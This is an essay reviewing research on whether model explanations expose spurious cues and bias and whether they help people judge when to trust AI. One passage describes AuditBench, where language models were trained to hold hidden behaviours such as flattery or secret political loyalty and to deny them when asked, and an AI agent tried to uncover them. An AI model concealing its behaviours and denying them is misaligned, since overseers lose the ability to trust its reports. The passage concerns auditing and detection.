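Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. A common check is whether these images belong to the same class as the image being explained. Spurious models did better on this check than normal ones, so the check could make a user more confident in a faulty model.

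### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the models might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw predictions with one kind of explanation or with none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

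| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. The paper's conclusion that no method was effective for unwarned people seems slightly too harsh. Unwarned people who saw maps or concept scores didn't reject the spurious model, but they rated it one point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated both at 4. The training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

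The warning alone did not help. People who were warned but given no explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 and the normal model a 3, probably because they could see only predictions and had nothing to check the warning against. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than one point.

The paper concludes that these explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the user already has in mind. According to the surveys, the explanations should help people like the engineer with the knee X-rays, but she has no cue in mind.

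### Newer methods

Several groups have since tried to find cues that nobody had named in advance. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested spectral relevance analysis, which sorts relevance maps into groups. They used planted cues under harder conditions, with little data and very few pictures that broke the link between cue and class. The method worked poorly when the cues were complex or such pictures were very rare.

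Explanations worked better for correcting models. Delzer and Bender found that correction methods based on explanations generally beat the others. The most consistent one makes slightly altered images that change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, had more success with sound. They collected real recordings in which two sounds occur together, such as applause and laughter, and trained one classifier on applause with laughter and another on applause without it. They did the same for four other pairs. To check whether the classifiers trained with the second sound relied on it, they tested them on recordings without it. Four of the five got significantly worse. The liquids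 classifier, trained on clips that included women's speech, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The fifth, for dogs recorded with clocks, did no worse without the clocks, so it served as a control.

The search for cues then went like this:

1. Silence parts of each clip, a tenth of a second at a time, and record how the classifier's answer changes.
2. Keep only the 10% of the clip that matters most.
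3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have a language model boil the descriptions down to a few recurring concepts, and keep those on which at least three of the six agree.

The results included laughter as a cue for applause, male speech for cars and "speaking" for liquids, but not clocks for dogs. For birds recorded in wind, the only cue was "continuous sound", which a person would have to play back to recognise as wind. None of these cues appeared for the classifiers trained on clean recordings.

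This is progress on the engineer's problem, since nobody told the system to check for laughter. But the test was easier than her problem because every applause clip in the contaminated training set contained laughter. Some descriptions were also wrong, such as "explosion" for dense clapping and "sneezing" for a small dog. Others were ambiguous: "crowd noise" listed for applause could be a shortcut or a valid clue.

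In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for false alarms. They point out that older concept methods test whether a concept, such as a microscope lens at the edge of a picture, can be predicted from the numbers inside a network. If most of the melanoma pictures in the test collection show the lens, any network that recognises melanoma will seem to encode the lens too. Their method instead divides the variation in those numbers among the diagnosis and all the listed concepts together, so it attributes to the lens only the variation that the others don't explain.

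One test of the new method used skin-cancer models trained with a lens pasted into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. For the model that had never seen the lens in training, the new method assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however closely the lens was associated with melanoma in the test collection. One older method assigned it up to 12%. As the models' actual reliance on the lens grew, the new method's figure rose from about 0% to 43%.

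The user still has to list the concepts, but the method also reports how much of the variation they leave unexplained. A large remainder suggests that the list may be missing something. A user who listed wrists and finger joints would at least get that warning. The warning doesn't identify what is missing, and the remainder can also be large because the network stores a listed concept in a form that the method can't read.

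### Shifting gender inside a language model

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to make decisions. Testing these models often doesn't require a planted cue, because the likely sources of bias are obvious. To check whether a model's credit ratings depend on gender, an auditor can change "male" to "female" in the application and compare the answers, as Collier did at St George's. But that test misses proxies for gender, such as an applicant's name or hobbies.

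Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change gender inside the model instead. This requires white-box access, which is permission to examine a model's internals and not only its inputs and outputs. A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in those numbers. The audit works in four steps:

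1. Find the direction. The researchers run sentences with masculine and feminine associations through the model. They weight each sentence's internal numbers by how strongly the model links it with one gender, and combine them into a single direction, *v*.
2. Neutralise the application. They set the applicant's gender to "unknown" and remove whatever the internal numbers already contain along that direction.
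3. Shift the numbers towards "masculine" or "feminine" by 11 different amounts and record the prediction each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the predictions. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

In symbols, the model's internal numbers **h** become

**h**′ = **h** − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*

where *v̂* is the direction at length one, ρ is how far the application already leans along it, and λ runs from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine).

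The researchers applied this to four invented decision tasks. Small open models rated the credit risk of 1,000 real applicant profiles, decided on university admissions, answered medical exam questions, and convicted or acquitted defendants based only on something the defendants had said. For race, the researchers built the direction from sentences in African American and mainstream white English.

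On admissions and medical questions, both the internal shift and the changed words mostly produced differences of less than one percentage point. This is useful because it shows that neither method finds bias everywhere. On credit questions, their results often disagreed. In the table, a negative number means that the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

| Model | Internal shift | Changing the stated gender | Using names given almost only to one sex |
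|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

The last column is the best evidence for the method. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names from US birth records, and Llama and Fin-Llama3 showed much the same bias that the internal shift had suggested. For these two models, an auditor who only swapped "male" and "female" would have missed the bias or got its direction wrong. The effect shrank when the researchers included names that both sexes use.

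The results with names also show that someone could have found this bias without white-box access, by choosing better inputs. The internal shift gave the researchers a reason to look for it. The shift also changed the influence of other facts in the application, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers added names.

The first column of the table is a slope per unit of λ. Fully masculine and fully feminine are two units apart, so on the researchers' definition Llama's −5.1 implies a gap of about ten points between the extremes. The other columns are differences between two groups, so signs are easier to compare across the columns than sizes.

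The court results are harder to accept at face value. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, shifting race towards "black" along one direction raised convictions by 19.7 points per unit. A second direction, built from different sentences, raised them by 4.6. Cyberey and colleagues stress that the two effects never had opposite signs, but an auditor who had to report the size of the bias would need to know which estimate to trust. And when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points.

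That last result comes from an ordinary prompt that a court clerk might type, whereas shifting a model may put it in a state that no real text would produce. Both results can be correct if a model has learned to be careful when someone mentions race but not when it has to infer race. The internal test finds a dependence that could matter in some situations, but the auditor needs realistic inputs to find out which ones. Nobody planted a bias in these models, so there is no known correct answer to settle the disagreement.

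### Looking for planted biases in clinical models

Two studies from 2026 used an AI agent to audit models whose hidden behaviours the researchers already knew. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it had a tool that generated many varied prompts and collected the answers. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best prompting tools. One that shifts the model's internal numbers in a direction associated with honest answers lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

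Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases closer to the surveys' concerns than those behaviours, which weren't group disparities. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical exam questions with one of three prejudices: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, giving young patients aggressive treatment, or giving Asian patients low doses.

They confirmed each bias with pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's sex, age or race. To pass, a model with the race bias had to choose the low dose for at least 60% of Asian patients and at most 30% of the others. The second limit excluded models that had learned to prescribe low doses to everyone. In all, 163 models passed.

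The auditing agent started with ten of a model's answers, three of which involved the bias. It was told only that the model might be biased. It could send the model more questions, including clinical cases it wrote, and then had to describe the bias. A separate model scored the description from 1 to 5.

The agent recovered the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. The models' written reasoning largely explains this pattern. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the reasoning openly used race in 79% of the biased answers about race, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. When the agent had no internal tools, it did better the more often a model's bias appeared in its reasoning.

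The agent could also request one of three internal tools. One lists words that the model's internal numbers are close to producing, another lists concepts that seem to be active in those numbers, and the third is the same honesty push that failed in *AuditBench*. All three helped the agent identify racial bias. In one case, the agent without tools had concluded only that the model made unsound decisions. After seeing the word list for a 35-year-old Asian man, which included "ethnicity", "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", the agent correctly reported underdosing.

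The honesty push lowered the average score on the age bias slightly, by 0.21 points. One example shows how this can happen. A question described a patient taking valproic acid, and the altered model replied as if the drug were lithium. The agent suspected a shortcut from bipolar disorder to lithium, spent a whole audit on that idea and never tested age. Its score for that model fell from 3.1 to 1.0.

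So the internal tools helped most with the bias that the models' reasoning usually revealed, and least with the one it concealed. That is discouraging, although it may be partly because the agent stopped early. Without tools, it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns. A more persistent auditor might have caught the age bias without access to the model's internals, by writing one case, changing the patient's age and comparing the answers.

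How experimenters plant a bias also affects how easily it is found. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Wang and colleagues found that common training methods can damage a model's medical knowledge or make its reasoning sound unnatural, and that this damage is associated with how much the tools reveal. The tools revealed more about models with the race bias when those models had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about models with the gender bias when they had kept more of their conversational skill. These are correlations, but they make it risky to rank tools using only one set of planted biases.

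### Ten audits that disagree about the ranking

A buyer who can't see inside any model may still want to know which one is least biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten published or purpose-built tests of occupational gender bias on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. In some tests, the model had to choose between two equal candidates or say whether it agreed with a statement. In others, it had to describe a person or work out whom a pronoun referred to.

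Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, both widely cited, did not, because their questions about stereotypes are so direct that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer.

The eight tests didn't agree on which models were worse. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every test ranks the models identically and 0 if every model has the same average rank. They got 0.07, below the 0.12 average for randomly shuffled rankings. With eight tests and nine models (Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates), they could have detected strong agreement but not weak.

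The models may have been too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller ones. Some of the tests then became more internally consistent, meaning that the two halves of a test's questions ranked the models more similarly. But the tests still didn't agree with one another, even on the six weaker models alone. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

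The direction of the bias depended on the task. When models had to pick a candidate, they tended to favour women, but when they described people freely, they followed male stereotypes. In a social class version, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, while their descriptions of people still leaned mildly towards the stereotype. A company that screens applicants and a company that generates stories could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

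The tests had only 12 to 40 questions each, and the researchers rebuilt them instead of running the original code. They estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 250 questions instead of 40 on one test, and about 1,000 instead of 32 on another. Longer tests would reduce the noise, but a hiring test and a storytelling test would still measure different things.

### From planted biases to natural ones

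Failing to find a planted bias is stronger evidence about an explanation method than finding one. Planted cues are usually strong. In the 2022 study, for example, a model counted as spurious only if it followed the tag more than 85% of the time. Planted cues also tend to appear one at a time and be unrelated to the right answer. A method that misses such a cue will probably miss fainter ones too, but a method that finds it may still fail on a model that relies slightly on each of a dozen proxies.

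Natural biases can also look like knowledge, as the asthma rule did, and no experimenter would have thought to plant that rule. Tests with planted cues can show whether a method reveals that a model uses a cue, but not whether anyone would recognise the use of that cue as a fault.

Controlled tests are still the only way to measure false alarms properly, because the experimenters know that a normal model ignores the tag. With natural biases, researchers have to find another way to show that a model relies on a cue. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers with real cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. If a classifier seems to treat a certain actor's name as a sign of a good film review, the researchers collect bad reviews that mention him and test whether the classifier calls them good more often than reviews without the name.

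Changing the input can also reveal many natural biases. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave AI agents invented identities that differed in race, gender or politics and had them make everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They collected 506 situations in which agents with different identities chose differently. They rewrote unsuccessful scenarios up to three times without correcting for the extra attempts, so some of the 506 are probably due to chance. The method could find only differences linked to the three traits they chose to vary.

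Attempts to find natural biases from a model's internals are less advanced. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes an effort to predict from these internals whether a model would become biased in realistic use, but the researchers had too few models and too many ways of analysing them to draw strong conclusions.

Interpretability methods have produced some promising leads. Rane and colleagues examined a network that predicted from brain scans whether people were binge drinkers, with 60% accuracy. Their method indicated that the network relied on people's sex. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model prompted to identify abnormal chest X-rays relied heavily on a concept the researchers labelled "wiring". The images that best matched this concept showed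 wires from pacemakers and heart monitors, which suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Testing the model on chest X-rays of patients who have the wires but no visible disease would show how often that cue misleads it.

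## Whether explanations help people notice bias and judge when to trust

The "wiring" concept found in the chest X-ray model is useful only if somebody looks at it and sees a problem. Most people who use a model have less time than the researchers who found that concept, and they usually see one prediction at a time. Experiments can show what these users do with an explanation, but the results are easy to misread because studies often don't distinguish between trusting the model more, judging better when to trust it, and detecting bias.

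Suppose a loan officer follows 90% of a model's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. An explanation that raises these figures to 95% and 65% has increased her trust, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. The difference

P(follows advice | advice is right) − P(follows advice | advice is wrong)

is still 30 points, and her trust is better warranted only if that difference grows. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Detecting bias is a separate matter. She might catch many of the model's errors without noticing that most of them affect reliable borrowers from the east side. Or she might notice the pattern and still not know which refusals to overturn.

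### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known experiment comes from the paper that introduced LIME, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

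The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and asked again.

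| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the explanations probably caused much of it. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Repeating the questions may have made some students suspicious, and 12 of them had already thought of snow from the predictions alone. The students also never judged a good classifier. If LIME's pictures made people distrust every classifier, the number who trusted this one would have fallen too, so the experiment can't show that their trust became better warranted.

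Noticing the fault didn't always end a student's trust in the classifier, either. After seeing the explanations, three students still trusted it and only two failed to mention snow, so at least one of the three had mentioned it.

A less famous experiment in the same paper is in some ways better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first used accidental features, such as the word "Posting" in the header, which appeared almost only in messages about atheism. The researchers removed many such words by hand for the second. The first was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%).

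Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both classifiers and were good at picking the one that worked better on web pages, even though the other had higher test accuracy. In this case, they needed only to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion over three rounds, with new people in each round. Each improved classifier took just under 11 minutes of their time in total.

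### An apartment with three bathrooms

The wolf experiment used a post hoc explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested models that people can read, in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

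People who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it in the sense that they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better to accept the model's prediction than to adjust it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's weights also reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't follow the predictions more closely, though, and the second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in confidence.

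The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because every bathroom added $350,000. People who saw the model's weights corrected this error less than people who saw a black-box model. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to the national level, gave the same result.

In the third experiment the effect disappeared. There, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned that a model existed. This let the researchers calculate how much weight each person gave to the model's advice:

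weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Again, people gave the simple, readable model no more weight than the complex black box. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were as good as the others at correcting its overestimate of the apartment's price.

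Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. In the fourth experiment, they showed half the participants a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The readable model again made people worse at correcting the error when they did not see the message. Participants who saw it did better whether or not their model was readable, and the difference between those two groups was no longer significant. This fits the distraction theory, though a message that points straight at the problem would probably help whatever the cause.

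The experiment tests the surveys' assumption that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes, although it involved overpriced apartments rather than biased decisions about people. Its participants saw a far simpler model than most officials ever will. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that they read the model's weights to design the test case that misled participants, which would have been harder with a black box. Readability therefore helped people who were looking for a weakness and had time to construct a test, even though it hindered those who were trying to price an apartment.

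### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might do better than crowd workers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study in *JAMA*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

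The clinicians first diagnosed two cases each without a model, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith's article from the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

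| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians performed much worse with the biased predictions, and the heatmaps did little to reduce this harm. With heatmaps, they did 2.3 points better on the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a benefit of several points remains possible. They also did 1.5 points better on the standard model when they had heatmaps. Clinicians did 14.2 points worse with the biased model than with the standard one when they had no heatmaps, and 13.5 points worse when they had them. If the heatmaps had helped people recognise the bad model, this gap should have shrunk by much more.

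The task required several steps of inference. Malcom and Smith report that heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A clinician would have to see that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model was relying on the patient's age instead of the lungs. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which left little chance to notice a pattern across patients.

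Heatmaps haven't helped much more when specialists used an ordinary model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the gain from adding heatmaps wasn't significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias in their methods. One of the eight found that explanations showing how an image would have to change to get a different answer produced more trust and satisfaction than heatmaps. Its participants weren't medical experts, and higher trust doesn't show that they relied on the model more wisely.

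### Judgements of fairness

In the medical study, clinicians had to work out the bias from a picture. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used explanations in words, some of which named race outright. They trained a logistic regression on the Broward County records that ProPublica had published, with race as an input, and recruited 160 crowd workers. Each worker saw six defendants, with one of four styles of explanation:

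- influence: how much each input counts in the model as a whole
- demographic: how often people in each category reoffended
- sensitivity: which single change to this defendant would reverse the prediction
- case-based: what happened to similar defendants in the training data

Each worker saw predictions for six defendants, two of whom would have received a different prediction if their race alone had been different. Half the workers saw predictions from a version of the model trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce the racial bias. All the workers rated how fairly the software had made each prediction, from 1 to 7.

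Workers rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair, and they drew this distinction more sharply with the two styles that explain a single case than with the two that describe the whole model. The sensitivity style exposed the problem best. From it, the reader learns that the software would have predicted that this man wouldn't reoffend if he had been white. This is essentially the test that Collier ran at St George's, and both would miss bias that enters through a proxy.

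The explanation lowered ratings among people who thought it unfair to use race, but the third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral input weren't troubled by it. Dodge and colleagues treat these views as held before the task, but they asked about them afterward, so the explanations could have influenced the answers. They also found the sensitivity style's distinct effect only after adding personal attitudes to their statistical model, so it is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established fact.

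People who generally favoured machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw explanations of the whole model. Some of them may have taken an orderly process as a sign of fairness in itself. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can compare styles of explanation but can't show that any of them is better than no explanation. The workers also didn't have to make any decisions about the defendants.

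### Noticing a bias and acting on it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether noticing unfairness leads to fairer decisions. In the study, 350 crowd workers predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers added invented details to real loan files and trained two kinds of model biased against women. One used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Both kinds recommended 60% of the men and 40% of the women each worker saw.

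Some workers also saw a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant. They were more likely to call the model unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included the university. In both cases, workers with charts accepted fewer women than workers without them, so their decisions were less equal even when they had recognised the bias.

Workers' comments suggest how this happened. They judged universities by their own idea of prestige when they had no chart, but some accepted the model's assessment when they saw one. One worker who saw a chart explained a prediction of late payment with "The applicant didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the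 model's advice was no longer shown.

Accuracy also rose, because the researchers had assigned gender so that women in the data repaid less often. Anyone who relied on gender would be right slightly more often. By the loan officer's measure, following this model more closely could count as better-justified trust. Relying on a model more when it is more accurate doesn't guarantee equal treatment if inequality is built into the outcomes.

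Halfway through, the researchers told the workers that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Among workers whose charts included the university, this information led to more unfairness ratings and more equal decisions, with a drop in accuracy of about one point. Among those without charts, it didn't significantly change how equal the decisions were. Workers who had both the charts and the information made decisions no more equal than workers who had neither, so the information seems mainly to have undone the harm that the charts had caused. Even after being told of the bias, one worker wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

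In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found another way explanations can change decisions without improving judgement. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Three groups received the same recommendations from a model whose errors followed gender stereotypes. One group saw explanations highlighting gendered words, another saw explanations highlighting words about the job, and the third saw no explanations.

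Participants who saw gendered words highlighted considered the model less fair and overrode it more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, puts the difference in override rates at 4.5 percentage points. Many of these overrides went against the stereotype, for instance by classifying more women as professors, and this narrowed the gap between men's and women's error rates. Explanations with job-related words widened the gap. Neither group got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

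A made-up example shows how the gap can narrow without better judgement. Suppose the model labels 20 women as teachers, but ten of them are really professors. A participant who distrusts the model overrides four of the 20 labels at random. On average, this corrects two of the professors and mislabels two of the teachers, so there are still ten errors, but the number of mislabelled women professors falls from ten to eight. The errors may now be distributed more fairly, even if the participant didn't detect any of them.

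It also makes the result depend on which words the explanation highlights. If a model discriminates through inputs that look legitimate, its explanations will look legitimate too, and Schoeffer and colleagues found that such explanations led people to reinforce the stereotype.

Daish, Dix and colleagues reported a more optimistic result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026). They asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Each participant made decisions unaided, with AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The gap between each participant's accuracy on black and white candidates was, on average, smallest with the charts.

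The number of decisions could explain this. Participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with advice and 32 with charts. The unaided decisions covered only four candidates of each race, so a single lucky guess moves someone's accuracy for that race by 25 points, and even a fair person will usually show a gap. The last column gives the average gap that chance alone would produce if everyone were 60% accurate for both races, which is close to participants' actual accuracy.

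| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| AI advice and bias charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect of the differing numbers. That is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic, which explains the whole pattern. The charts were also randomly generated and the advice was balanced between the groups, so participants had no real bias to find. At most, the experiment could show that reminding people about bias makes them more careful.

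### Reasons in fluent prose

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap but may also be more persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which written explanations supporting a model's answer led people to rely on it too much. People tended to believe long explanations that sounded plausible, without checking whether they were accurate or even consistent. The paper proposes showing such explanations only when the user's trust is low, on the theory that a wary reader will examine them more critically and be less likely to reject good advice.

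These experiments concern wrong answers, not group disparities, but the lesson probably applies to both. In the tests with planted medical biases, the models' written reasoning usually revealed the race bias but seldom the age bias. A doctor who read it would have had a fair chance of noticing the race bias and very little chance of noticing the age bias. Competent-sounding reasoning could make the age bias even harder to suspect.

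### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once the three outcomes are kept apart.

| Experiment | Trust or perceived fairness | Telling good advice from bad | Noticing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves | Fell sharply | Not tested | Improved, but with no control group |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, apartments | Little change in how closely people followed the model | Worse in three of four experiments, unless people got a warning | Not tested |
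| Dodge and colleagues, defendants | Varied with the style and with views on race | Not tested | Best when the explanation named race |
| Jabbour and colleagues, patients | Not the main outcome | No significant improvement | Not the main outcome |
| Goyal and colleagues, loans | Seemed less fair if the chart showed gender | More accurate but less equal decisions | Improved for gender, not for the proxy |
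| Schoeffer and colleagues, occupations | Seemed less fair if gendered words stood out | No improvement | People reacted to the words, whether or not the advice was wrong |

The task explains much of the remaining variation in results. Explanations worked when they showed something anyone could recognise as wrong, such as snow, a message header or the word "race". They failed when people had to infer the fault, as they usually must with hidden bias, from details such as bone density, the name of a college or the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

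A related idea is that explanations help when they let people check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews evidence that explanations often fail to produce appropriate reliance, sometimes reduce it, and can make a model seem more useful without improving decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports some exceptions. In an experiment described in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with 18 correct and 6 incorrect recommendations. The explanations helped people check the image itself. But the wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of bad advice from that of difficult images.

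A reader can check an X-ray for fluid because the evidence is in the image, but no single loan file shows whether a lender refuses too many reliable borrowers from one side of town.

Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The students who noticed the snow had training in machine learning, but crowd workers without it spotted the meaningless headers, and clinicians with years of medical training did badly with the biased models. Expertise can matter, since recognising the asthma rule required medical knowledge. But none of these experiments gave experts and laypeople the same explanations of the same biased model, so we can't separate the effect of expertise from the difficulty of the task.

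The evidence on prior warnings is better because some experiments randomly assigned who received one. The red message about unusual apartments removed the readable model's disadvantage. In the 200-person study of dog classifiers, only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. A general warning alone did little in either the dog or loan experiments. People seem to need both a reason to suspect a model and a way to check that suspicion.

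This is a problem for the surveys' argument that explanations should lead people to suspect bias. Somebody had to know that the lending model favoured men before they could tell the workers. The apartment message is more practical, because software could flag unusual cases even if nobody knew what the model gets wrong. It would not help with a bias against a large, ordinary group such as women.

### The people being judged

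Most of these participants acted as officials. Applicants and defendants see only their own case, and a favourable result may affect how they view it. Deck and colleagues cite one experiment in which people found nearly every style of explanation acceptable when the system's output was positive, and another study in which perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand a biased distribution. A good explanation should lower trust in that case.

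Amsterdam's Smart Check showed that welfare recipients have particular reason to care. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and Britain, which the society's institute for human development ran with economists in Toulouse. Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human official's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. About a fifth of the American sample and half of one British sample received benefits.

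*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* reports that many people would accept a few more errors for a shorter wait, but that welfare claimants were more reluctant than others to accept AI, however it traded speed against accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, while claimants were better at judging non-claimants' views. A government that tested its system on the general public, or asked the public what claimants want, would therefore overestimate claimants' willingness to accept it.

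The researchers also told some participants that they could appeal to a human official. This raised trust slightly but didn't change the basic preference. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether giving reasons would have worked better than a right of appeal.

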